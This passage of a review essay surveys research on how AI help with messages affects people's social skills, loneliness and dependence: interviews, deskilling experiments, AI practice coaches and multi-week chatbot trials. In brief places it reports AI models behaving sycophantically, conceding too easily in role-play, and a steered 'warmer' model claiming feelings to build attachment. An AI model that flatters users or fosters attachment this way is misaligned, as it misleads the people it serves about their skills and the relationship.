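Ren and Cho interviewed twelve students from several North American universities and based their findings on a preliminary analysis of six of the interviews. The students sorted their academic messages from the past six months into groups, such as emails to an instructor. They had used AI in 62 of the 80 groups involving teaching, administrative or support staff, but in only 6 of the 30 involving other students. They felt free to write to friends however they liked, but they felt an email to a professor had to be right the first time, and many doubted that they could sound professional.

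Some students only had AI check their spelling, while others let it work out what to say and write the whole message. Ren and Cho modelled this fullest use of AI and compared it with writing the same email alone. They based their model of unaided writing on students' descriptions and a standard theory in which writers move back and forth between planning, drafting and reviewing.

| Step | Writing alone | Delegating to AI |
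|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to say | The student works out what to ask for and how to put it | A prompt as short as "ask my professor for an extension" leaves this to AI |
| Drafting | The student writes the email | AI writes the email |
| Checking | Does it make the point? Does the tone suit the relationship? Is the format right? | Does it look like AI wrote it? Does it sound like me? |
| Fixing a problem | The student finds an example, a template or an old email, learns from it and rewrites | The student cuts or replaces a sentence, or skips this step |
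| Getting a good reply | The student gains confidence in their own communication | The student gains confidence in using AI |

Students do much of their learning when something is wrong with the draft. For example, a student might not know how formal to be with a professor she has met twice. If she is writing alone, she might ask to see an email a classmate sent him, notice how it opens, and remember that next time. If AI wrote the draft, she can delete a sentence that feels wrong without finding out what would have been right. The AI draft also suits professors in general rather than this one, because a short prompt leaves out all their past interactions. None of the students reworked an AI draft as a whole.

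Delegation also creates new work. Students who delegated their writing to AI checked whether it sounded like them and whether it looked machine-made, which a student who writes her own email has little reason to do. Ren and Cho leave open whether delegating saved the students any effort overall.

The two models also suggest how delegating to AI could lead to more delegating. A student who doubts her writing might ask AI to write an email, get a warm reply and give AI the credit. When the next email is due, she has had no more practice and is no more confident, so she delegates again. The interviews support the first step, since students named low confidence as a reason for using AI. Ren and Cho call the rest a hypothesis because they didn't follow anyone over time.

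The comparison may also make writing without AI look better than it is. Not every student who gets stuck looks for an example, and some would send a clumsy email or none at all. An AI draft can also serve as the example. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants, a 25-year-old woman, used AI to work out how to disagree with her family. She didn't copy its text, but she said, "I'm kind of learning the structure by heart." She uses the AI draft much as Ren and Cho's unaided writer uses a classmate's email, but this depends on her writing the message herself.

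### AI that speaks for someone entirely

A *social media clone*, an AI built from someone's personal data, could post, reply and chat as that person without asking each time, whereas a student who delegates an email still decides to send it. For *Social Media Clones* (2025), Liu, Shirvani and colleagues recruited 14 people through posts on Facebook, X and LinkedIn and showed them eight imagined uses for a clone, such as commenting on friends' posts or turning down invitations. Six of the 14 then each invited three friends. These 18 friends looked at most of the same ideas and chatted for five minutes with a simple clone of the person who had invited them. The researchers made each clone with GPT-4 from 100 of that person's messages. The six then came back to read the conversations.

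People liked the idea of having a clone more than hearing from one. Ten of the original 14 welcomed handing over tasks such as keeping up with friends' posts or introducing themselves to new contacts. One wanted to support his friends without constantly scrolling for their posts. But six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased to hear from a clone, and one said it could affect how she wanted to continue the relationship. Friends in that position would still be giving the friendship their own time while the other person gave almost none. Participants were most negative about clones that hid that they were clones, such as the one that turned down invitations.

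Some of the working clones made mistakes that revealed they were imitations. When a friend asked one about the worst movie it had ever watched, it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. He knew that the woman it was imitating had never seen the film, and he trusted the clone less after that. A clone built on a current model would probably be harder to catch in such a mistake than these were in early 2024.

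Some participants expected to start copying their own clones. One man thought he could choose traits he already wanted to work on and learn them by watching the clone, which he saw as personal growth. One woman wondered whether she would still be herself or just trying to live up to the clone. Others worried that they would get less practice at conversation because the clone would be talking for them. These were predictions, since no participant had a clone running on their own account.

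### When use tapers off and when it becomes a habit

About half the participants in *From Content to Strategy* said AI had made little or no difference to their relationships, yet most of them wanted to keep using it. Carina said it made her less harsh, and Wendy said it helped with her emotions. Those who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time. Jimmy treated it as a tutor while getting to know his girlfriend, asking it what to do next. He says he can now handle similar situations himself. Maggie noticed that AI's replies start with empathy, explain it and then make suggestions. When she disagrees with someone, she now acknowledges their good intentions before giving her own view.

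This pattern makes sense if some needs end once a person learns something, while others recur. Someone who has learned to raise a complaint gently doesn't need the same advice again, but a person who uses AI to calm down after a quarrel may want it after the next one too.

People can also use AI less without having learned much. Jimmy needs less advice on finding a girlfriend because he now has one. Some participants found AI helpful but used it less because they were afraid of relying on it too much. Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted chatbots to encourage people to use them less, by giving less help as the user improved. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bike, and another thought AI should perhaps stop answering when she kept asking the same question.

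For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from 290 US residents aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and a newsletter for interns. Seventy-four participants agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. This group typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the length of their sessions did not clearly differ.

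Many of the people who felt dependent described going to AI before trying anything themselves. They asked it about schoolwork, where to eat and how to handle a relationship, and one felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Lisa, by contrast, asked AI only when she was out of ideas. Trying first gives people some practice and something to compare AI's answer with, so whether they try first may matter as much as how often they ask.

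The most alarming reports of lost social skill came from people describing someone else. One described a person who couldn't communicate without asking a chatbot what to say, and another described someone who couldn't respond until they had asked AI. Bystanders may notice a decline that the user misses, but they may also exaggerate a habit that irritates them. One participant who felt dependent, however, said that a chatbot's feedback had made them more social and better at communicating.

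People in this group who felt dependent on AI were rarely emotionally dependent on it. On average, the 74 disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, and only five said they used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. A study that relies on those questionnaires could therefore miss people who never feel attached to ChatGPT but can't write a difficult text without it.

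Long-term use does not always mean that a person has failed to learn. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes autistic people who use ChatGPT to find the subtext in other people's messages and to give their own a professional tone. Some of them may always want this help, just as a person with dyslexia may always want a spellchecker.

The accounts suggest that people are more likely to stop needing AI's help if they ask it to explain a situation and then write or speak for themselves. People learn less when AI writes the text for them, especially if they mainly want to be done with the message. But those who ask for explanations may already have been more eager to learn, and that may explain as much of their progress as the way they used AI.

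### How well people can judge their own skill

None of these researchers tested anyone's ability to communicate without AI. Jimmy and Maggie may be right about what they learned, but they also gained experience with real people over the same period, and they can't know how well they would communicate if they had never used a chatbot. Coco sometimes wonders whether she would still communicate well if she stopped using AI. In Milton and colleagues' study, one participant who felt dependent suspected that chatbots had given them "false security" about their skills.

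The questions may have influenced the answers too. *From Content to Strategy* asked people whether they felt more capable of handling similar situations alone or would still prefer to rely on AI. Someone who had never thought about this might say they felt more capable because it is the more flattering answer.

The samples are also too small and self-selected to show how common any of this is. Half of a 26-person sample is only 13 people. People who tried AI once, disliked the advice and forgot about it were unlikely to answer a post looking for users. Most participants were under 30, so the interviews provide little evidence about couples who have been married for decades.

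The interviews also mostly leave out the other people in these relationships. Liu and colleagues did interview friends on both sides, and so learned that the clone was wrong about *The Room*. Jimmy's girlfriend and Maggie's family could have told interviewers whether Jimmy and Maggie had really become easier to talk to.

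## Experiments on skill: after the help is removed, and after practice with AI

Experiments can test how well people like Jimmy and Maggie would manage without AI, which interviews couldn't show. Researchers give AI help to randomly chosen people, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. The clearest experiments of this kind used schoolwork and puzzles rather than conversation. Other researchers have had people practise difficult conversations with AI, and some of these researchers then tested how well the participants did on their own.

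### When the help disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and about half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 every solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and people could skip any problem, so skipping was a fair sign that they had stopped trying.

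This experiment probably overestimated the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members.

Liu and colleagues fixed this when they repeated the experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to leave out. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions, then took it away so that both groups lost help at the same point. In another experiment, 201 people answered five practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test, with or without GPT-5, then three more without it.

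The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment, which everyone did alone.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group | Effect size for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The AI group did worse every time, but the gap shrank to 6 points in the fairer fractions experiment. The difference in skipping could be due to chance. The effect size of 0.2 is small, though it appeared after only about 15 minutes.

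Such a short session probably didn't make adults forget fractions. Some of them gave up. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 9 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, which is about half of the 17-point gap in problems solved. The control group had also just had more practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower and harder. They also think people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

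What people ask AI for may matter. In the repeated experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

People chose how to use GPT-5, so this correlation doesn't show that hints are harmless. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it at all, solved 89%. They had worked alone, like the control group, so their better results must have another cause, such as more determination or luck in a group of only 37. The groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, but three problems measure ability only roughly.

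Liu and colleagues cite firmer evidence from a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students practised maths with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work reduced the harm but did not remove it.

### Cheap help and dear help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much help people took by deducting points for it. They had 124 university graduates solve logic puzzles that required putting six objects into the only order that fitted five clues. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes in one of three groups, then worked alone again. They were randomly assigned to a group that could get no help, help for a small deduction of points, or help for a larger one. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct place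 of one object per request.

All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, by 1.66 in the group with expensive help and by 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This is weak evidence that easy help reduces learning, because the gap between no help and cheap help was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

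Wu and colleagues' other findings compare people by how they chose to use help. People who asked for help ended up placing 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and people who didn't ask placed 3.86. People who worked alone for more of their time before asking also improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for starting ability. Wu and colleagues describe this only as an association. Someone who enjoys puzzles may both put off asking for help and learn faster.

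People's results with help also did not reliably predict their results without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted final scores from performance in the middle 20 minutes, their predictions were too high for people who had asked for help.

### From fractions to apologies

Social skill differs from arithmetic in ways that could make the damage larger or smaller. One difference is feedback. In the fraction experiments, anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution on the screen. After an apology, the only feedback is the other person's reaction, which is often hard to read, since a friend who says "it's fine" may not mean it. If ChatGPT wrote the apology, senders don't get even that feedback on their own words, so they may lose more than someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem.

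An apology also has no single right answer. Typing "answer?" finishes a fraction problem, but someone who asks AI to write an apology still has to decide whether it suits the friend and the offence. They may compare two versions and notice why one sounds grudging. They get some practice in judging messages this way, though not in writing them, and they get neither if they send the draft unread.

Participants in the fraction experiments also had GPT-5 for nearly all of the problems they did before the test, whereas people who have AI write their texts still get most of their social practice face to face, without help. Any loss of skill should therefore be smaller for them, except perhaps for teenagers who keep up most of their friendships by phone.

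The tendency to give up may carry over to difficult conversations more easily than a loss of knowledge, because people can avoid these conversations by leaving a message unanswered. If instant drafts make writing alone feel slow and unpleasant, someone without access to a chatbot might put off replying even though they could still write a good reply. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by counting how many awkward messages people leave unanswered.

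None of the studies examined here measured how well people converse, apologise or handle conflict unaided after a period of having AI write their messages. This is the central gap in the evidence on deskilling. The fraction and reading experiments make it plausible that delegation weakens social skill, but they can't show that it does.

### Practising a quarrel

Researchers have ways to test unaided conversation, because people who build AI practice partners need to know whether the practice works. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a Stanford system, built on GPT-4, for practising conflict. The system uses a standard theory that sorts what people say in a dispute by whether they appeal to interests (what each side needs), rights (rules and fairness) or power (threats).

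A user might argue with a simulated roommate and threaten to kick them out. The system identifies the threat as a use of power, writes alternative messages that use other strategies, and shows how the roommate would react to each one. The user picks an alternative or keeps their own message, and the argument continues.

In the trial, 40 people watched a four-minute video about these strategies and got a written summary. Half then practised with the system. Finally, everyone had a text-chat conflict in a new situation, without help. They knew they were talking to a real person, who was a researcher and didn't know which participants had practised.

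People who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 in the other group. They made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5, and used power 1.0 times, compared with 2.9. They also scored somewhat higher on a quiz about the strategies, but that difference could be due to chance. One person who had only had the video and summary said the strategies were easy to read about but "a lot harder to implement and stick to".

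This is good evidence that a short practice session can change what people say to another person. It is weaker evidence for AI in particular, because the comparison group had no practice, and role-play with a friend might have worked as well. The researcher on the other side also followed a pattern that made them more predictable than a real roommate, answering threats with threats and giving way to repeated cooperation. The test came straight after the practice, so it couldn't show how long the improvement lasted.

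Some people learned the strategies but didn't want to use them. Two of the 20 who had practised appealed to interests only once in the final conflict, although both did well on the quiz. One explained that they were stubborn and didn't want someone who had been rude to get their way.

*Rehearsal* also reports that when GPT-4 was simply told to play the angry person, it gave in too soon and offered solutions the user hadn't earned. A version that tracked how heated the conflict was hardly ever softened. The full system gave way only when the user tried something that might work on a person. Newer models may play the part better than GPT-4, but someone who practises with a sycophantic chatbot could still win every rehearsal and be unprepared for a real person who doesn't back down.

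### Learning to respond to bad news

Noora, another Stanford program, helps autistic people practise empathic replies. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested it over four weeks with 30 people aged 11 to 35. Noora reads out a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job, and asks whether it is positive, neutral or negative. The user then types or speaks a reply. If the user replies "Well mine isn't", Noora explains that this may sound uncaring and gives a better reply that the researchers wrote in advance.

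The researchers gave half the participants access to Noora and asked them to answer ten remarks a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The others went on a waiting list. Before and after the four weeks, everyone talked by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist, who slipped in remarks about, for example, having woken up with a headache. The Noora group responded with empathy to 17% of these remarks before and 51% after. The waiting-list group's rate went from 29% to 31%.

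The video conversation is the most valuable part of the trial. Koegel told Stanford University (2025) that much research on AI shows autistic students improving within a program but doesn't show that they improve in real life. In the video conversation, Noora's users did better at speaking with a person without AI help.

The trial has weaknesses. After a technical fault in Noora, the researchers removed the first ten people assigned to it and recruited replacements, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. The Noora group also started with lower scores, and people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the second time anyway, though that is unlikely to explain all of a 34-point rise. Koegel and colleagues reported no later test, and they counted a reply as short as "Bummer" as a success. They left the question of whether such replies help anyone make friends or keep a job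 to future research.

Noora's users could already tell good news from bad in 93% of the remarks, but most didn't know what to say. They were like the Reddit user who was sorry but couldn't find a way to say so, except that they had to find the words themselves when using Noora.

An automated coach can also teach rules that are too strict. Two human raters agreed with Noora's marking 85% of the time. They thought "Sorry to hear that. Me too" was fine, for example, but Noora marked it wrong because it turned attention to the speaker. Many autistic people object to the idea that only they should adapt, since other people misunderstand them too. *NeuroWise* (2026) describes a system for adults who aren't autistic. They talk to Alex, a simulated autistic partner, while a bar on the screen shows how stressed Alex is and a coach suggests how to respond.

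### Coaching in comfort

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of AI coaching. In it, 968 Americans comforted an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes. Some got written comments from an AI coach between conversations and could ask it questions. Others watched two short videos by a communication expert, some had both the coach and the videos, and the rest went straight on to the next conversation.

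A language model gave people points when they encouraged the other person to say more, acknowledged feelings or showed understanding. It deducted points when they gave unwanted advice, talked about themselves or brushed feelings aside. Compared with no feedback, the videos raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26.

These effects are large for a session of about 20 minutes, but they are averages, and three short conversations measure any one person imprecisely. Only 22% of the people with the coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without feedback.

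People without feedback had just as many conversations but barely improved, so the coach's comments must account for most of the gain, at least over such a short time. The conflict trial did not include a group that practised without feedback, and its comparison group had no practice at all.

GPT-4o coached people, scored them and played the person in trouble, so people may partly have learned to respond in ways it scores highly. Kumar and colleagues therefore showed pairs of conversations to 150 other people and asked which would make someone feel more heard. These raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time when the scores were ten points apart, but about half the time when the scores were one point apart. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average, an improvement people would notice less than the scores suggest. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would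 prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, though the curve they fitted to the raters' choices implies something closer to 58%.

Coached participants mostly used their own words. They used one of the coach's suggested sentences in full in only about 1% of conversations, although about a quarter of conversations contained a three-word phrase from its examples, such as "it sounds like". Their replies also stayed far more varied than those of AI models in the same role.

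People can overestimate or underestimate their own social skill, which is a reason for caution about what they say in interviews. After the conversations in Kumar and colleagues' study, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated only 9% as doing so effectively. The model's ratings may be too harsh, but participants' self-ratings also had almost no relation to their scores. In the conflict trial, people who had practised reported using more force than the comparison group, although they had made fewer threats.

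The coach was absent during the test conversations, so people applied its advice unaided. But they did so only a few minutes later, with another AI playing a stranger. Comforting a husband or an old friend draws on shared history, which the trial didn't test.

### Better replies with AI still present

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and often-cited trial, measured something different. Its 300 participants came from TalkLife, an online peer-support service. All of them had a short lesson on empathy and then replied to ten existing posts. Some could ask an AI called HAILEY to suggest changes to their drafts, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", and could accept them with a click.

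Replies written with HAILEY's help averaged 1.77 on an automatic measure of empathy that runs from 0 to 6, about 20% higher than the 1.48 average for replies written without it. Other TalkLife members preferred the replies with AI help 47% of the time and the ones without it 37% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest.

People who reported difficulty writing supportive replies benefited most. They averaged 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, compared with 1.60 for other people without it. This supports the argument for AI as a means of access, since the tool more than made up for the difficulty. But people reported their difficulties after the task, so having HAILEY's help may have influenced who reported any.

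HAILEY was available for all ten replies, so we can't tell from these scores whether anyone learned from it. About 70% of participants said they felt more confident supporting others, but confidence is weak evidence of skill when people judge their own abilities so inaccurately.

| Trial | Tested without AI help? | Tested with a real person? | Tested again later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict practice (*Rehearsal*) | Yes | Yes, by text chat | No |
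| Noora (Koegel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by video | No |
| Comforting someone (Kumar and colleagues) | Yes, the coach was absent | No, AI played the other person | No |
| HAILEY (Sharma and colleagues) | No | No, people answered existing posts outside the service | No |

The last column shows the most serious weakness. People often do well straight after a lesson but forget it within weeks, and most will need to calm a quarrel or comfort a friend long after they stop practising.

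### What supporters wanted to keep for themselves

Interviews with people who tried a similar tool help explain which kinds of AI assistance they would accept. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a copy of Reddit with two AI buttons. "Generate" writes a whole reply to a post, and "Improve" suggests changes to a reply the user has started. Fifteen people used it to answer real posts from mental-health forums before being interviewed.

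Eight of the 15 normally read such forums without replying, because they felt uncomfortable writing to someone in distress. Some of them said the tool would make them more willing to reply. One was afraid of saying the wrong thing and liked having a "launch pad".

Participants still wanted to decide what the reply should say and which suggestions to accept, and they wanted the reply to sound like them. Two said they would normally draw on their own experiences to show the person who posted that they understood, which the AI could not do. One of them found that the tool saved no effort, because its replies didn't match what they would say or how they would say it.

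The order of work mattered as well as the amount. One participant felt the work was shared about equally and preferred to write a reply first and then use "Improve". Two others felt they were mostly cleaning up the AI's writing, and one of them wished the roles had been reversed. This resembles the difference between assistance and delegation, but someone who starts from a full draft may edit a lot and still not feel like the author.

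Five participants said the suggestions gave them ideas they wouldn't have had, and others noticed that "Improve" often proposed asking the poster a question. However, the tool showed what to change but not why, so a user who saw "Don't worry" crossed out had to guess what was wrong with it. Noora gave a reason each time, which makes it easier to apply the lesson in other conversations. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people wrote better without the tool afterward, so the participants may not have retained the new ideas after the session.

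One person worried that easy replies would make supporters less empathic, because having to work out what to write had made this person think about how the other person felt and how they would want to be treated in that position. They would use the tool for an anonymous stranger but not for anyone they knew. A forum moderator thought that someone in crisis could feel worse if they learned that a reply came from AI, because it would show that nobody could be bothered to write one.

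### Trying first

People who practised conflict, used Noora or comforted a simulated stranger had to write or say something before they got feedback, and this practice improved what they did alone. People in the fraction experiments could get the answer before they tried, and they did worse alone as a result. So AI may help people learn if it gives feedback on their own attempts, but hinder them if it supplies a finished draft.

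The comparison is only suggestive, because these studies differ in many other ways. People in the practice trials were there to learn a particular skill, and the researchers tested them on that skill. People paid a fixed fee to solve fraction problems may just have wanted to finish. No experiment described here randomly assigned people to get either finished messages or comments on their own messages and then tested them without AI.

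Writing a draft before getting help may not be enough to build skill, either. TalkLife members wrote a draft before HAILEY suggested anything, but about 65% of them then typically put its sentences straight into their replies. Noora and Kumar's coach commented on responses people had already finished, so people could only use the advice on their next attempt. The second attempt may therefore matter as much as the first. The conflict system is a partial exception, because its users could swap their own message for one it had written and still did better afterwards.

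Researchers could settle much of this with a study of people who already use AI for personal messages. For two months, they would randomly assign each person to get finished drafts, get only comments on their own drafts, or write without AI. Each participant would then try to resolve a dispute with a trained stranger, once by text and once in person, and do both again six months later. The researchers could also ask a friend of each participant whether that person had become easier or harder to talk to. Neither the strangers nor the friends would know which group the participant was in.

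Even if comments turn out to be much better for learning, many people might not ask for them. In the repeated fractions experiment, everyone with GPT-5 could have asked it for hints, but most asked mainly for answers. Someone who wants to get an awkward apology over with may likewise ask AI to write it.

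## Trials that gave people a chatbot for weeks

Most of the experiments on skill ended within an hour, too soon for anyone's friendships to change. In other trials, people talked to a chatbot regularly for two to five weeks, then reported how lonely they were and how attached they had become to it. These trials are relevant to two of the critics' arguments: that chatbots replace contact with people, and that they make dealing with people seem like hard work.

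### What the questionnaires ask

Loneliness is a feeling, so even someone with dozens of friends can be lonely. Most of these trials measured it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which participants rate how often each of up to 20 statements applies to them. Researchers measure contact with other people separately, often with the six-question Lubben scale.

| What researchers measure | Sample question |
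|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often do you feel that "I lack companionship"? |
| Socialising | How many of your friends do you see or hear from at least once a month? |
| Emotional dependence | How sad did you feel when your conversations with the AI ended? |
| Problematic use | Have you tried to cut down on using the chatbot and failed? |

The last two questions are typical examples, and the wording varies between studies. Feeling a little sad when a conversation ends is also much milder than distress that disrupts someone's life, so an increase in that sadness doesn't establish that people are experiencing such distress.

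The Lubben scale counts the relatives and friends a person is in touch with, rather than the time spent with them. Few people gain or lose someone they are in touch with monthly within four weeks, so a trial that relies on this scale could miss a fall in the time people spend together.

### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

In the randomised trial from the OpenAI and MIT research on ChatGPT, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a topic condition (personal, non-personal or free choice) with a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). This description follows the summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025).

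The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less with other people and reported more problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano describe these associations as small.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the result about heavy users is only a correlation. For example, a woman whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week might respond by talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night. By the end of the month, she might be lonelier and see fewer people because she has lost him and the friends they shared, rather than because of the chatbot.

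Adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for a participant who became lonely later. To learn whether an hour a day does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour and others to five minutes, but Fang's team set only a minimum time.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so comparing its nine groups could not reveal an effect that ChatGPT had on all of them equally, such as making everyone slightly lonelier. On average, participants became a little less lonely over the month and socialised a little less. ChatGPT could have caused either change, but so could the time of year or answering the same questions again.

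In a news report carried by the MIT Media Lab, Fang mentioned both of these limits and said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily have bad effects.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano's own trial included a group that used no chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Both groups were to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and send screenshots as proof. Participants did so on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 finished the trial.

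The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about things like whether people were happy with their friendships and would have support in a crisis. But a trial with about 78 people in each group would detect a true effect size of 0.2 only about one time in four, so this one could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

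The groups did differ in one way. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale. By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people. Chatting with Replika may have encouraged users to look for friends, which would be good, or it may have left them feeling a lack of company. The study's questions don't let us tell which explanation is right.

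Replika wasn't especially habit-forming, either. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, compared with 22% of the Replika users who said they had kept using the chatbot. But the researchers paid these users to try a companion chatbot, and people who seek one out may find it much harder to stop.

The more humanlike participants considered Replika, the more they credited it with helping their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly associated with their social health scores. Those who credited it may have noticed a benefit the questionnaire didn't detect, or they may have liked Replika and overestimated how much it helped.

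Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025), with 149 participants. The researchers encouraged some of them to talk to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini about their feelings and relationships every day, and told the others to use AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also said they liked spending time with other people, increasingly so over the five weeks. The displacement argument predicts the opposite, although people who enjoy company more don't necessarily seek it more often.

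### A chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

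Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by around 2% both among those who texted a chatbot called Sam and among those who kept a diary. Students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat, so those texting Sam weren't simply ignoring it.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li thinks this may be why the chatbot failed to reduce loneliness. She told UBC News that a person talking to a chatbot can receive a lot, but "you never have the chance to give something back." Her explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how much support students gave.

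A fellow student can also become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end, and that partners had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from students meeting someone who could invite them to a study group, rather than from the texting itself.

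The trial showed no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, and their loneliness changed by about the same amount in both cases. The risk would be that a student chats with Sam instead of texting a new classmate, and so may miss a real chance to feel less lonely.

Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and a university is full of people to meet. The study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults. For someone with nobody to text, the diary is the more relevant comparison, and Sam was no better than the diary at reducing loneliness in students.

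Other experiments have had more favorable results. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five in which talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than YouTube, video games or social media did. Timing probably explains the difference, as Li suggested to 404 Media. People do feel less lonely if researchers ask them right after a chat, she said, but "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard." Her own trial measured loneliness the day after the two weeks ended.

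### Warmer and colder AI

Companies can choose how friendly or formal a chatbot is, so it matters whether friendliness itself affects users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers, called a *steering vector*, associated with seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting different amounts of this vector. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. The coldest was formal and distant. A written instruction to be friendly could have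 had a similar effect, but the steering vector let the researchers adjust the warmth in even steps, and participants couldn't easily talk the AI out of it.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the versions and a type of topic, either personal and emotional matters or British political issues. The table compares results for the warmer versions with those for the colder ones, either averaged over the month or measured at the end. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

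| What participants rated | Warmer AI minus colder AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, could be chance |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer AI became less appealing with time. People found it 11 points more engaging than the colder AI in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

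About 23% of individual participants also showed this pattern, growing sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warmer AI instead of a colder one, one more will show it. They call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, but it is much milder than an addiction. It describes whether people's ratings rose or fell over a month, and someone could fit it without having any trouble stopping.

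Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They were twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a parallel study who had talked to it only once. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions of the AI.

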